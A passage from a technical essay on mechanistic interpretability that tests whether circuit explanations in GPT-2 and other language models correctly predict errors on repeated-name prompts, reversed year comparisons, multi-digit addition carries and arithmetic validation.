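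This is a good reason to test predicted failures on the full model. Someone who tested only the isolated circuit would have seen it answer correctly and concluded that repeating "Mary" doesn't interfere with the mechanism, when in the full model it interferes considerably. It would also be wrong to conclude from the circuit's high scores that it is more robust than the model, since the ablation has removed the difficulty.

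The functions that Wang and colleagues assigned to individual heads generalised better than the three-step summary. Nainani and colleagues found that most heads kept these functions, even on prompts where the algorithm should fail completely. Adding 10 edges between the circuit's heads for DoubleIO, and 20 for TripleIO, brought its behaviour closer to the full model's. These edges feed additional information into existing heads, so the circuit needed no new heads.

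The original circuit lacked these edges because Wang and colleagues found it on sentences with no second "Mary". The circuit could still be a good description of how the model handles those sentences.

### The order of the names

The order of the first two names also affects the result. Nainani and colleagues traced this effect through head 2.2, one of the two previous-token heads. These heads record which name came before a given token, and the induction heads use that record. In "Mary and John went", "John" is recorded at "went" and "Mary" at "and". In "John and Mary went", the positions are swapped. The induction heads need only one of these records when only John is repeated, but they can use both when both names are repeated. A difference in how well head 2.2 writes the two records could then give one name an advantage.

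*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traces the two orders separately in GPT-2 small, using features extracted from the model's activity instead of whole heads. The results generally agree with the head-level circuit but show subtle differences, even on standard prompts, between the orders, which earlier studies had treated as the same task. Averaging over both orders can therefore hide a difference in error rates, so anyone who repeats the experiment should report each order's rate separately.

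### Why the error rates differ

Wang and colleagues found errors on 23.4% of their test sentences, and Nainani and colleagues on about 11%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because an error rate of 11% in 200 prompts has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Both studies used GPT-2 small and compared the same two names, so the most likely cause is the prompts. They could differ in the wording of the extra mention, its distance from the final clause, and how often each name comes first. Wang and colleagues' additions read rather oddly. "Mary had a good day" can follow a statement that Mary and John had a long argument, and one of the five additions is "Mary was an enthusiast person". Six of their 15 templates are single sentences, such as "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary", and have no natural gap for a separate sentence about Mary.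 The controls use the same additions, so awkward wording alone doesn't cause the errors, but it could make the model more prone to them when a name is repeated.

Wording seems to matter much less on ordinary prompts, which repeat only one name. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tests GPT-2 small on standard sentences made from a smaller set of names, places and objects. It reports a logit difference of 3.73, close to the 3.55 in Wang and colleagues' table, and the model favors the right name on every prompt in the sample. A single repeated name is a strong enough cue to withstand changes in wording. When both names are repeated, the competing signals leave a smaller margin, so small changes in wording can decide the answer.

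The hit rate for this prediction is therefore best given as a range, from about 11% to 23%, until someone runs both sets of templates with the same controls. An error rate measured precisely on one set of templates can still be a poor estimate of how often repeated names cause the model to make errors in general.

### How much of the prediction came true

The circuit explanation correctly predicted the direction of the effect. Both studies found that repeating the indirect object weakens the model's preference for it, and Wang and colleagues' control shows that repeating the subject does not. The change from 0.4% to 23.4% is hard to attribute to the prompts' general oddness, because the control sentences are almost as odd. The errors also involve the components that the explanation identifies, since the S-inhibition heads attend to the additional mention and most of the circuit's heads function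 as usual.

The three-step algorithm, taken literally, predicted the wrong size of effect. If the algorithm has no name left to output, the model should perform at chance, but it did far better than that in both studies. The prediction of a specific wrong answer on TripleIO also failed. The graded version of the algorithm returns "John" there, while the model still favoured "Mary" on average by more than one logit. The studies can't test for a specific answer on DoubleIO, because the algorithm gives none and the comparison between two names allows only one kind of mistake.

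The explanation could still be right if something outside the circuit provides the correct answer. Wang and colleagues had some evidence that their circuit was incomplete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two got worse by the same amount. For heads chosen at random or by class, they usually did. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The full model evidently has ways of choosing the right name that the circuit lacks, although it may use them only when its usual heads are missing.

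The MLP layers are another possibility, since the explanation covers only attention heads. On ordinary prompts, removing any single MLP layer after the first had little effect, but removing all of these layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model gave "John" the higher logit. Something in those layers is necessary for the task, and Wang and colleagues left its role for later work.

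The other possibility is that the circuit does more than the algorithm describes. If the S-inhibition heads favour the second "John" because it is the subject of the final clause, they will still do so when Mary is repeated, and the model will usually be right. This would explain the misses without involving components outside the circuit. It would also mean that the circuit never quite followed the rule "remove every duplicated name", and only appeared to because the duplicated name was always the subject.

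A simple experiment could distinguish these explanations. A researcher could use sentences in which the repeated name is not the subject of the final clause, or in which that subject occurs only once, and record where the S-inhibition heads attend. If the heads attend to the subject, the algorithm needs to be revised. If they attend to the repeated name and the model still answers correctly, another part of the model must be making the correction.

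None of this explains why GPT-2 small gets 0.7% of standard prompts wrong. The algorithm answers all of those prompts correctly, so it does not predict the errors, and Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit reproduces few of them.

### The mechanism in other models

Both repeated-name studies used GPT-2 small, which is very small by current standards. Another model should at least use a similar mechanism on ordinary sentences for a similar prediction to make sense. There is fairly good evidence that other models use a similar algorithm, but weaker evidence that they implement it with similar heads.

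*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, with the same sequence of duplicate detection, inhibition and copying. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to all the names, but head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium seems to lower the subject's score directly. This head could help the larger model choose the right name when both are repeated, but only if it responds to the subject's role in the sentence rather than to the usual repetition signal.

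*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) finds that algorithms and types of component tend to recur across model sizes. The heads involved can change during training while the algorithm stays the same. This suggests that a prediction about the effect of repeated names might carry over to another model, but a prediction about a specific head would not.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence, covering six models from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Schiffman looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry the information for the task, rather than for heads. In every model, he found these directions at the repeated name between a quarter and half of the way through the layers, and at the final token about three quarters of the way through or later.

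This closely resembles the sequence in GPT-2 small, where the duplicate-token and induction heads write at the second "John" and later heads use that information at the end of the sentence. Reversing the signal at either position made all six models favour the wrong name. Removing it at both positions lowered performance towards chance, even though the removed directions made up less than 5% of the dimensions in each model's residual stream. Schiffman could also use two linear steps to predict the right name on new sentences almost perfectly from the state at the repeated name alone.

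His prompts came in pairs that differed only in which name was repeated. The results show that the models use the state at the repeated name, but they don't show what happens when there are two such states. A researcher could test this by measuring the same directions at the second "Mary" in a DoubleIO prompt and checking whether the model encodes a competing signal there. If it does, the researcher could then remove that signal and see whether the errors disappear.

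Attempts to find the individual heads in other models have had mixed results. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened three models with about a billion active or total parameters for heads with the attention pattern of a name mover. In Pythia 1B, one head stood out, with a selectivity score of 19.9. The best candidates in OLMo 1B and OLMoE scored only 4.3 and 7.7, and the pattern was spread over more heads. All of these heads are only candidates, because a head with the right attention pattern may not contribute to the answer.

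*Test, then Route* (2026) reports a causal test in Gemma-3-4B that swapped the roles of the two names and measured how much of the resulting change each head carried to the final token. The strongest head accounted for only 27% of the change, and three of the top ten showed no tendency to copy names. Because the effect is spread across many heads, it would be difficult to trace a failure on a repeated-name prompt to a short list of them, even if the failure occurred as predicted.

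In larger models too, a circuit can depend on the number of people in the sentence. Rai and colleagues found circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using several kinds of two-person sentence and tested them on sentences with three people. With one of their discovery methods, a circuit found on a mixture of two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that mixture and 0.63 on the three-person sentences. Changing the order of the names mattered less. A circuit found on sentences with the indirect object first had a faithfulness of 0.96 on those sentences and 0.86 on sentences with the subject first.

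Adding a third person would also be useful in the repeated-name test. Given "Mary, John and Sarah went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to", the three-step algorithm removes Mary and John and outputs "Sarah". It now makes a definite prediction that a researcher can compare with the model's full output. The sentence allows either Mary or Sarah as the recipient, so "Sarah" would not be an error. But a strong shift towards "Sarah" when the text repeats "Mary", and back towards "Mary" when it repeats "Sarah", would be better evidence for the stated rule than a drop in the logit difference between two names.

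## Year comparison: a circuit active in the wrong sentences

Repeating both names caused errors in GPT-2 small by breaking an assumption about the prompt. The model also has a circuit that makes later years more probable, and it causes errors when it is active in some sentences where the correct year is earlier.

### The task

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits most years into two tokens, here "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. They called the last two digits of the first year YY and varied them from 02 to 98. They drew the noun from a list of 120 things that can last for years, such as a dynasty or a pilgrimage.

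Many answers are correct, so a logit difference between two tokens would not be much use. Hanna and colleagues measured the probability difference instead:

probability difference = P(years above YY) − P(years up to and including YY)

The probability difference averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences, which means the model put between 82% and 91% of its probability on later years. Cutoff sharpness, the probability of the year just after YY minus that of the year just before it, averaged 6.0%. A model that always answered "99" would have a high probability difference but no sharp cutoff, so the cutoff shows that GPT-2 uses YY.

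The model's top answer was correct on every sentence, so Zhang and colleagues left the task out of their study of natural errors. Seeing this circuit fail requires writing different sentences.

### How the circuit compares years

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by path patching, using replacement prompts identical to the originals except that YY was 01. When a component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 receives "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17", it instead raises the probability of years after 01, so it no longer rules out the years from 02 to 32.

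The resulting circuit has seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9, plus MLP layers 8 to 11. It works roughly as follows:

1. At the final position, the heads attend to YY and copy it there. Read as logits, a head's output for 1732 favours "32" over every other token.
2. MLP 8 prepares this information for the later layers. Patching its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14%, while patching its routes through later MLPs lowered it by 39%.
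3. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years above YY. MLP 11 does much the same, but mainly for the first 50 years or so.

Each neuron in MLP 10 raises or lowers a fixed pattern of years by an amount that depends on YY. No single neuron does the comparison, but the ten most important ones add up to a rough version of "greater than".

When the circuit received the real prompt and everything else received the 1701 prompt, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When the inputs were swapped, it was −36.6%. A circuit that receives 01 presumably favours the years soon after 01, which come before YY in most sentences, so the negative value doesn't mean that the rest of the model prefers earlier years.

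Several later studies support this account on the same kind of sentence. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports 72% for its version of the circuit on sentences where GPT-2 reached 84%. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) keeps all the MLP layers and reports 76.8%. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) replaces the MLP layers with substitutes made of more interpretable units, and also traces the start year through head 9.1 to MLP 10. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) re-examines four claims about which components rely on which. For each claim, the components Hanna and colleagues named ranked in the top four, excluding layer 0.

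### Deriving the failure

The explanation describes a program that finds YY and then raises the probability of every year after it. The program doesn't check whether the sentence requires a later or an earlier year. Sentences of the form "lasted from … to" don't require this check because the answer is always later.

In "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be 32 or lower, but the program returns 33 or higher. If the circuit is active in this sentence, it will push the model towards a wrong answer.

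The explanation describes the comparison but not what activates the circuit, so it isn't enough to show that this sentence is in the failure set. It supports only the prediction that the model will favour later years wherever the circuit is active.

Errors on late years are much better evidence than errors on early ones. A random two-digit guess would be above 32, and so wrong, 67% of the time after 1732, but it would be wrong only 9% of the time after 1790. Cutoff sharpness is even better evidence, because a sudden rise in probability just above YY, in a sentence that asks for an earlier year, is hard to explain by guessing or by a general bias toward high numbers.

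A good control would swap the two verbs, as in "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17". This wording is just as stiff, but the program now gives the right answer.

### Sentences that ask for an earlier year

Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 on sentences that gave the start year first and on sentences that gave the end year first. GPT-2 favoured later years in both cases, which is correct only when the start year comes first. It also favoured higher numbers after "The <noun> lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", although BC years normally go down as time passes. The BC sentence is a less clean test because it could in principle continue with a year AD, which could be a higher number.

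They then ran the circuit alone, and it recovered more than 90% of the model's preference for later years on both kinds of sentence. When they patched the important components with the 1701-style input, the model's answers improved.

This is strong evidence that the circuit causes the errors. If it had been inactive, changing its input would have done little. But the improvement doesn't show that GPT-2 has a working "less than" mechanism. The circuit makes low numbers more likely when it receives 01, and low numbers are correct in these sentences. The word "ended" could have as little effect on the patched model as it had before.

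### Prompts that do and don't use the circuit

Hanna and colleagues also tried the circuit on several other prompts. The last column below gives the share of the full model's performance that remained when they ablated everything outside the original circuit.

| Prompt | Suitable answer | GPT-2's answer | Original circuit in use | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Above YY | Above YY | Yes | 98.8% |
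| "ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | Above YY | Above YY | Yes | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Above YY | Above YY | Yes, with additions | 67.8% |
| "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | YY or below | Above YY | Yes | Over 90% |
| "from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Usually below YY | Above YY | Yes | Over 90% |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Above YY | YY | No | – |
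| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | Below YY | Spread around YY | No | – |
| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | 05 | Often one above the last number | No | – |

The first three prompts show that the circuit also works outside wars and dynasties, for example on the price of a necklace. For the rising sequence, adding MLP 7 and two more heads to the original circuit raised recovery from 67.8% to 90.3%. Hanna and colleagues tested transfer in only one direction. They did not, for example, test a complete circuit from the price prompts on the year sentences. On other tasks, Rai and colleagues found that circuits transfer in one direction much more often than in both.

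GPT-2 fails on "17YY is smaller than 17" in the opposite way to the reversed sentences. The "greater than" circuit would give a correct answer, but GPT-2 uses a different set of heads and MLPs and repeats YY. Copying whatever followed the first "17" would produce this output, although Hanna and colleagues did not determine what those components do. Someone who knew only that GPT-2 has a "greater than" circuit would have predicted that it would answer correctly.

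Like the reversed sentences, the falling sequence calls for a number lower than YY, but GPT-2 doesn't use the circuit there and spreads its probability roughly evenly on both sides of YY. So being unable to do "less than" doesn't by itself make the model favour higher numbers. The circuit is the obvious candidate for why it favours them in the reversed sentences. The comparison is loose, though, because a list of numbers differs from a sentence about a war in many other ways.

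Different components also seem to handle different kinds of sequence. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) compares circuits for continuing simple series, such as digits and number words, with those for decreasing and "greater than" sequences. It finds a few shared parts but more differences.

### What switches the circuit on

Hanna and colleagues looked for GPT-2's default behaviour by giving it random sequences of numbers from the same century, where a higher or a lower number would be equally acceptable. After short sequences, the model mostly produced a number higher than the last one. This preference weakened as the sequences grew, and by 20 numbers about half of the continuations were lower. The same circuit also produced this preference.

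The circuit may be active by default whenever a number is followed by the start of another with the same leading digits, though strong evidence of some other pattern, such as a run of falling numbers, can turn it off. Alternatively, it may respond to anything resembling a range or an ordered list, whichever end comes first. Both explanations fit most of the table, but their predictions differ for a sentence such as "The letter of 1732 mentions another letter from 17". Because this sentence contains no range, the circuit should be active under the first explanation and inactive under the second. Neither explains very well why "is smaller than" turns the circuit off.

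Patching could hardly have found the circuit's switch, because the original and replacement prompts had the same words and differed only in YY. It could not reveal a component that responds only to the words.

The switch might act through the heads' queries, which help determine whether the heads attend to YY. Hanna and colleagues traced what feeds the heads' values, the information that they copy, but not what feeds their queries. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* rebuilt the circuit without this information. Connections to the queries from all earlier components would have made up more than half of the edges, so the rebuilt version includes only those from the early MLP layers.

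A better way to look for the switch would be to patch between a prompt where the circuit is active and one where it isn't. A researcher could take "The price ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" and "1732 is smaller than 17", copy the activity of one component at a time from the first to the second, and see which components make the cutoff at 32 appear. The "started" and "ended" sentences would not work, because the circuit is active in both.

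### How strong the evidence is

The evidence on the reversed sentences is mostly qualitative, and Hanna and colleagues acknowledge this about their generalisation tests as a whole. They published heatmaps showing which years the model gives higher probability for each YY, but no error rate or probability difference for either reversed sentence. Without these figures, readers cannot calculate a hit rate or a lift like the ones for repeated names.

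They also reported the prompts and the circuit together, without recording what they expected before running the model or explaining how they chose the prompts. The derivation above is easy to make once the circuit is known, but the paper doesn't show that anyone made it beforehand. The case is therefore weaker as a prediction than as an explanation of the errors, for which the component check is quite convincing.

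Later studies have done little to fill this gap, because they have mostly used sentences where the correct answer is a later year. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) restricts its dataset to prompts that the model answers correctly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tests the task on unusual prompts, but it creates them by inserting a long clause about an irrelevant discussion before the answer, and it keeps the order of the years the same.

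*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that the circuit may be less tidy than the short program. It breaks GPT-2's MLP computation into features, which are interpretable units with their own activation levels. Some features favour high numbers almost regardless of YY. Others look like entries in a lookup table, including one that affects the output years only when YY is 11. A fairly influential feature favours low numbers when YY is below 27. Goodfire chose these features using a single prompt, and its substitute for the MLPs matched GPT-2's token predictions only 59% of the time, so some of these details may not be true of GPT-2 itself.

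Hanna and colleagues also left open whether the MLPs compute the comparison or retrieve memorised answers. A general comparison should fail on reversed sentences for every YY, whereas a collection of narrow rules could fail badly for some years and hardly for others. Running the reversed sentences for all 97 values of YY and reporting each separately would help to distinguish the two. It would also show whether the feature that favours low numbers ever outweighs the rest.

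The same experiment would be easy to run on some larger models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE all choose a valid later year 99.6% of the time on the standard sentence. It scores them on two-digit tokens, as Hanna and colleagues did. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 would need a different scoring method because, as Zhang and colleagues note, they split numbers into single digits. After "1732 … 17", the next token could be a "3" that begins either 31, which is too early, or 39, which is valid, so a researcher would have to let the model produce both digits before judging the answer.

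## Arithmetic: sums that exceed what the mechanism computes

GPT-2's year-comparison circuit causes errors when it is active in the wrong sentences. An arithmetic mechanism can fail even where it should be active, because it uses too few digits to compute the answer. Someone who knows how many digits it uses can often predict the wrong answer digit by digit.

Addition is awkward for a language model because it writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit may depend on a carry that starts in the units column. People adding on paper avoid this problem by working from right to left and carrying as they go. A model has to account for carries before it writes the digits they affect.

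### How far the mechanism looks

In 44445 + 55555, the units digits add up to 10 and the digits in each remaining column add up to 9. The carry from the units column passes through all the other columns, so the sum is 100000.

Suppose a mechanism computes the carry into a column using only the next pair of digits to the right. It carries if that pair adds up to 10 or more. A second mechanism also uses the pair after that, so it also carries if the next pair adds up to 9 and the pair after it adds up to 10 or more.

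| Answer digit | Sum of its own pair | Sum of the next pair | One-pair mechanism | Two-pair mechanism | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred thousands | – | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Thousands | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-pair mechanism outputs 099900 and the two-pair mechanism outputs 099000. Both are wrong, but the hundreds digit shows which mechanism produced the answer. Two five-digit numbers can have about 200,000 different sums, so a model making random errors would rarely output either of these.

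The mechanism's reach also determines how many sums it gets wrong. The one-pair mechanism fails whenever a pair that adds up to 9 has a pair that adds up to 10 or more on its right, which happens in about 17% of five-digit sums with random digits. The two-pair mechanism fails only when at least two pairs in a row add up to 9 and the next pair to the right adds up to 10 or more, which happens in about 1.4%. A good control is 44444 + 55555, where all five pairs add up to 9 but there is no carry, so both mechanisms correctly write 099999.

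### A one-layer model trained on addition

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found a mechanism that looks two pairs ahead. Their model had a single layer with three attention heads, and they trained it only to add. To write the thousands digit of a five-digit sum, it works roughly as follows:

1. One head checks whether the tens pair adds up to 10 or more.
2. Another head checks whether the hundreds pair adds up to less than 9, exactly 9, or more.
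3. The remaining head adds the thousands pair and drops any carry.
4. The MLP layer combines the three results. There are 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 possible combinations, and each has one correct digit.

The ablations fit this account fairly well. The researchers measured loss, which rises as the model gives the correct digit a lower probability. On sums without carries, ablating the head that adds the pair raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. They didn't test the claim about the MLP layer.

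Since no head looks further to the right, Quirke and Barez concluded that the model can't handle a carry that has to cross two or more columns of 9s. Their examples are 45 + 55, which the model should get right, and 445 + 555, which it should get wrong. These sums also distinguish the two mechanisms:

| Sum | One-pair mechanism | Two-pair mechanism | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 + 55 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
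| 445 + 555 | 900 | 0 | 1000 |

The two-pair column follows Quirke and Barez's published pseudocode. They report low loss on sums like 45 + 55 and high loss on sums like 445 + 555, as a two-pair mechanism predicts. A second model, trained with a different random seed and optimiser, had the same weakness.

However, Quirke and Barez show the high loss only as noisy training curves. They give no accuracy for these sums and don't report what the model wrote instead of 1000, so there is no hit rate, exact or otherwise. Their table of final losses also complicates the claim, because sums in which a carry passes through a 9 have the lowest loss of any category, below 0.001, compared with 0.021 for sums without carries. But the low-loss category mixes easy cases like 45 + 55 with hard ones, and they call the figures "not very informative".

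The sum 445 + 555 is a better test of this model than 44445 + 55555. The model uses extra attention for the first two digits of a six-digit answer, and Quirke and Barez had not worked out what that attention does. The prediction of 099000 for 44445 + 55555 is therefore firm only from the thousands digit onwards. In 445 + 555, the thousands digit goes wrong, and their account covers that digit.

A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), removed the weakness. Of its 46 small models, trained on data with extra hard cases, 29 exceeded 99.99% accuracy on problems of up to 13 digits. These models still work from left to right, but when a carry is uncertain, they track the uncertainty and gradually resolve it instead of assuming there is no carry. Patching experiments on four worked examples supported this account.

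That algorithm is exact, so it computes every sum correctly, including 445 + 555. The failure was therefore specific to the one-layer model's algorithm, and writing the answer from left to right does not make it unavoidable. Quirke and Barez had also added sums with cascading carries to their training data, so the extra hard cases alone probably don't explain the improvement.

### One-digit lookahead in language models

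Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that general-purpose language models look only one column ahead when they add. Their rule differs from the one-pair mechanism above when the next pair adds up to 9. A carry may or may not arrive then, so under their rule the model guesses, with equal chances. For 44445 + 55555, it has to guess four of the six digits. If the guesses are independent, there are 16 equally likely answers and only one is right, so the rule predicts an error rate instead of a specific wrong answer.

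They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write numbers one digit at a time. The sums had two three-digit numbers, with 100 sums in each of five classes. The table gives the accuracy on the hundreds digit:

| Class | Example | Sum of the tens pair | Rule's prediction | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | Below 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | Below 9 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
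| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | Above 9 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the units crosses the tens | 246 + 155 | 9 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 9 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

Almost all the errors occur where the rule predicts them. Mistral made 52 errors on the 200 sums in the last two classes and none on the 300 controls. Gemma made 33 errors on the same 200 sums and 2 on the controls, a lift of about 25, but one more error on the controls would reduce the lift to about 16.

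But the rule predicts 100 errors on those 200 sums, and both models made far fewer. Different guessing odds wouldn't explain the gap, because a mechanism that uses only the tens pair can't distinguish the last two classes. If it guesses a carry 70% of the time, it will be right on 70% of the sums with a carry and 30% of those without. Whatever the odds, the two accuracies should add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so both models must be using some information from the units column.

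Baeumel and colleagues looked for this information with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a value from a model's internal activity. When the models wrote the hundreds digit, the probes recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models disregard the units. However, the carry depends only on whether the units sum to 10 or more, and a model could represent that without representing the digit itself. Probing for the carry directly would be a better component check. The study also doesn't identify a circuit, so its evidence concerns the algorithm and not the parts that implement it.

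Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit number as a single token, and it got the hundreds digit right at least 99% of the time in all five classes. Baeumel and colleagues therefore tested it on six-digit sums, where it had to write the first three digits before the last three. In 111382 + 111634, the tens digits produce a carry and the hundreds digits add up to 9, so the carry reaches the thousands. The answer starts with 223, but a model that misses the carry would write 222.

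Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like this, but not on sums with a carry straight from the hundreds. The paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart. It also has no six-digit sums in which the hundreds add up to 9 without a carry, so we can't check whether the two accuracies add up to more than 100% here too.

### Adding more than two numbers

Carries can get larger when there are more numbers to add. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28. If the units carry 2 or 3, the tens total is at least 30 and the carry into the hundreds is 3. Otherwise it is 2. The rule uses only the tens digits, which don't determine this carry, so its hundreds digit is a guess between 8 and 9.

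With four numbers, the largest possible carry is 3, so the rule has to guess whenever the next column's total ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues calculate the expected accuracy by treating every possible column total as equally likely. This underestimates how often the rule has to guess. Two digits have 19 possible totals, but 10 of the 100 combinations of two digits add up to 9. If the digits are random, every final digit of the column total is equally likely, and the expected accuracy is

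accuracy = 1 − m / 20

where m is the largest possible carry. The rule guesses on m out of every 10 sums and gets half of those wrong.

The next table compares both versions with the models' accuracy on the hundreds digit when the prompt includes one solved example.

| Numbers added | Largest carry | Published prediction | Prediction for random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
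| 2 | 1 | 97.4% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 92.8% | 90% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 87.8% | 85% | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 82.6% | 80% | 70.8% | 83.9% |
| 6 | 5 | 77.3% | 75% | 68.9% | 77.9% |

The rule predicts the general decline well. Gemma matches the published prediction closely partly because of the weighting, since it does three to six points better than the rule on random digits. Mistral does worse than both predictions on sums of four or more numbers.

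A matching curve is fairly weak evidence for the rule, because a mechanism that also looks only one column ahead could do much better than guess. In sums of four numbers, the units column produces a carry more than 90% of the time, so a tens total that ends in 9 will nearly always carry one more into the hundreds. A mechanism that had learned such regularities would get about 95% of these hundreds digits right. The five classes of two-number sums are a better test because they separate the sums where the rule fails from those where it succeeds.

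The rule also doesn't predict many of the models' errors. The units digit needs no lookahead, yet when adding four numbers, Mistral got it right only 66% of the time and Gemma 73%. Without a solved example in the prompt, Gemma's accuracy on the hundreds digit fell to 16% for eight numbers, where the rule predicts at least 65%. Baeumel and colleagues suspect the models rarely saw such long sums in training. They did not test larger models from the same families, which may have a longer lookahead.

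### Answers that many neurons vote for

A model that writes the whole answer as one token has no carry to pass from one step to the next. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four such models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =".

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. MLP layers from the middle onwards then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, are enough to recover most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. For example, one neuron raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction lies in that range.

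Each neuron's rule is too crude to give the answer, but several together can. To see how, combine the real neuron with two invented ones. The first invented neuron promotes numbers that end in 8, and the second promotes numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each adds one point, the scores for 226 − 68 include the following:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder of 2 | Total |
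|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The correct answer, 158, wins by one point. If the remainder neuron doesn't activate on this problem, 158 ties with 168 and 178. So we can also use this kind of mechanism to predict particular wrong answers, which should fit most of the active rules and break only those that were inactive or weak.

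Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons in Llama3-8B into types of rule, such as ranges, remainders and digit patterns. They then removed the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the rule, and by less on problems that didn't. Removing neurons from several rules that fit a given problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that didn't fit. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to right answers in the way the researchers describe.

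The evidence about wrong answers is much weaker. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. They tested whether the errors occurred because too few rules applied or because the neurons gave the correct answer too little total support. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which contradicts the first explanation. The correct answer did receive more total support on the problems the model got right, but the researchers describe the difference as only a slight advantage, and total support alone could not reliably distinguish the two groups.

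This may be because they measured support only for the correct answer. The model writes the answer with the highest score, so it can write 168 even when 158 has plenty of support. A fuller test would add up the neurons' contributions to each candidate number, take the highest total as the explanation's prediction, and compare it with what the model wrote. Counting exact matches on the 50 wrong answers would then show whether the neurons explain particular mistakes.

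A test like this needs enough errors. Zhang and colleagues left addition out of their study of model errors because the test set contained only seven errors. Nikankin and colleagues found their circuit using only problems that the models answered correctly, so they may have missed components that matter mainly when an answer is wrong.

They caution that models which write one digit at a time may work differently, so their account is compatible with a lookahead limit in Mistral and Gemma. Llama-3-8B could have both problems, with crude rules inside each three-digit token and missed carries between tokens.

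### Checking an answer without redoing the sum

A limited mechanism can also cause failures when a model checks someone else's arithmetic. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples," and asked whether each solution was valid. The researchers first put a wrong number in either the equation or the final sentence and traced the circuit that detected it.

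The circuit relies on attention heads, called consistency heads, that respond to whether the result of the equation matches the number in the final sentence. If one number is 16 and the other is 13, the model can detect the error from the mismatch without computing 5 + 8.

This explanation implies that the model should miss a wrong number if it appears in both the equation and the answer. In "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the two numbers match, so the heads don't detect an error. Solutions with 16 only in the equation make good controls, because they contain the same false equation.

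Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with 1,000 pairs of solutions for each of eight templates. A model scored a point only if it rejected the wrong solution in a pair and accepted the correct one.

| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% | 96 |
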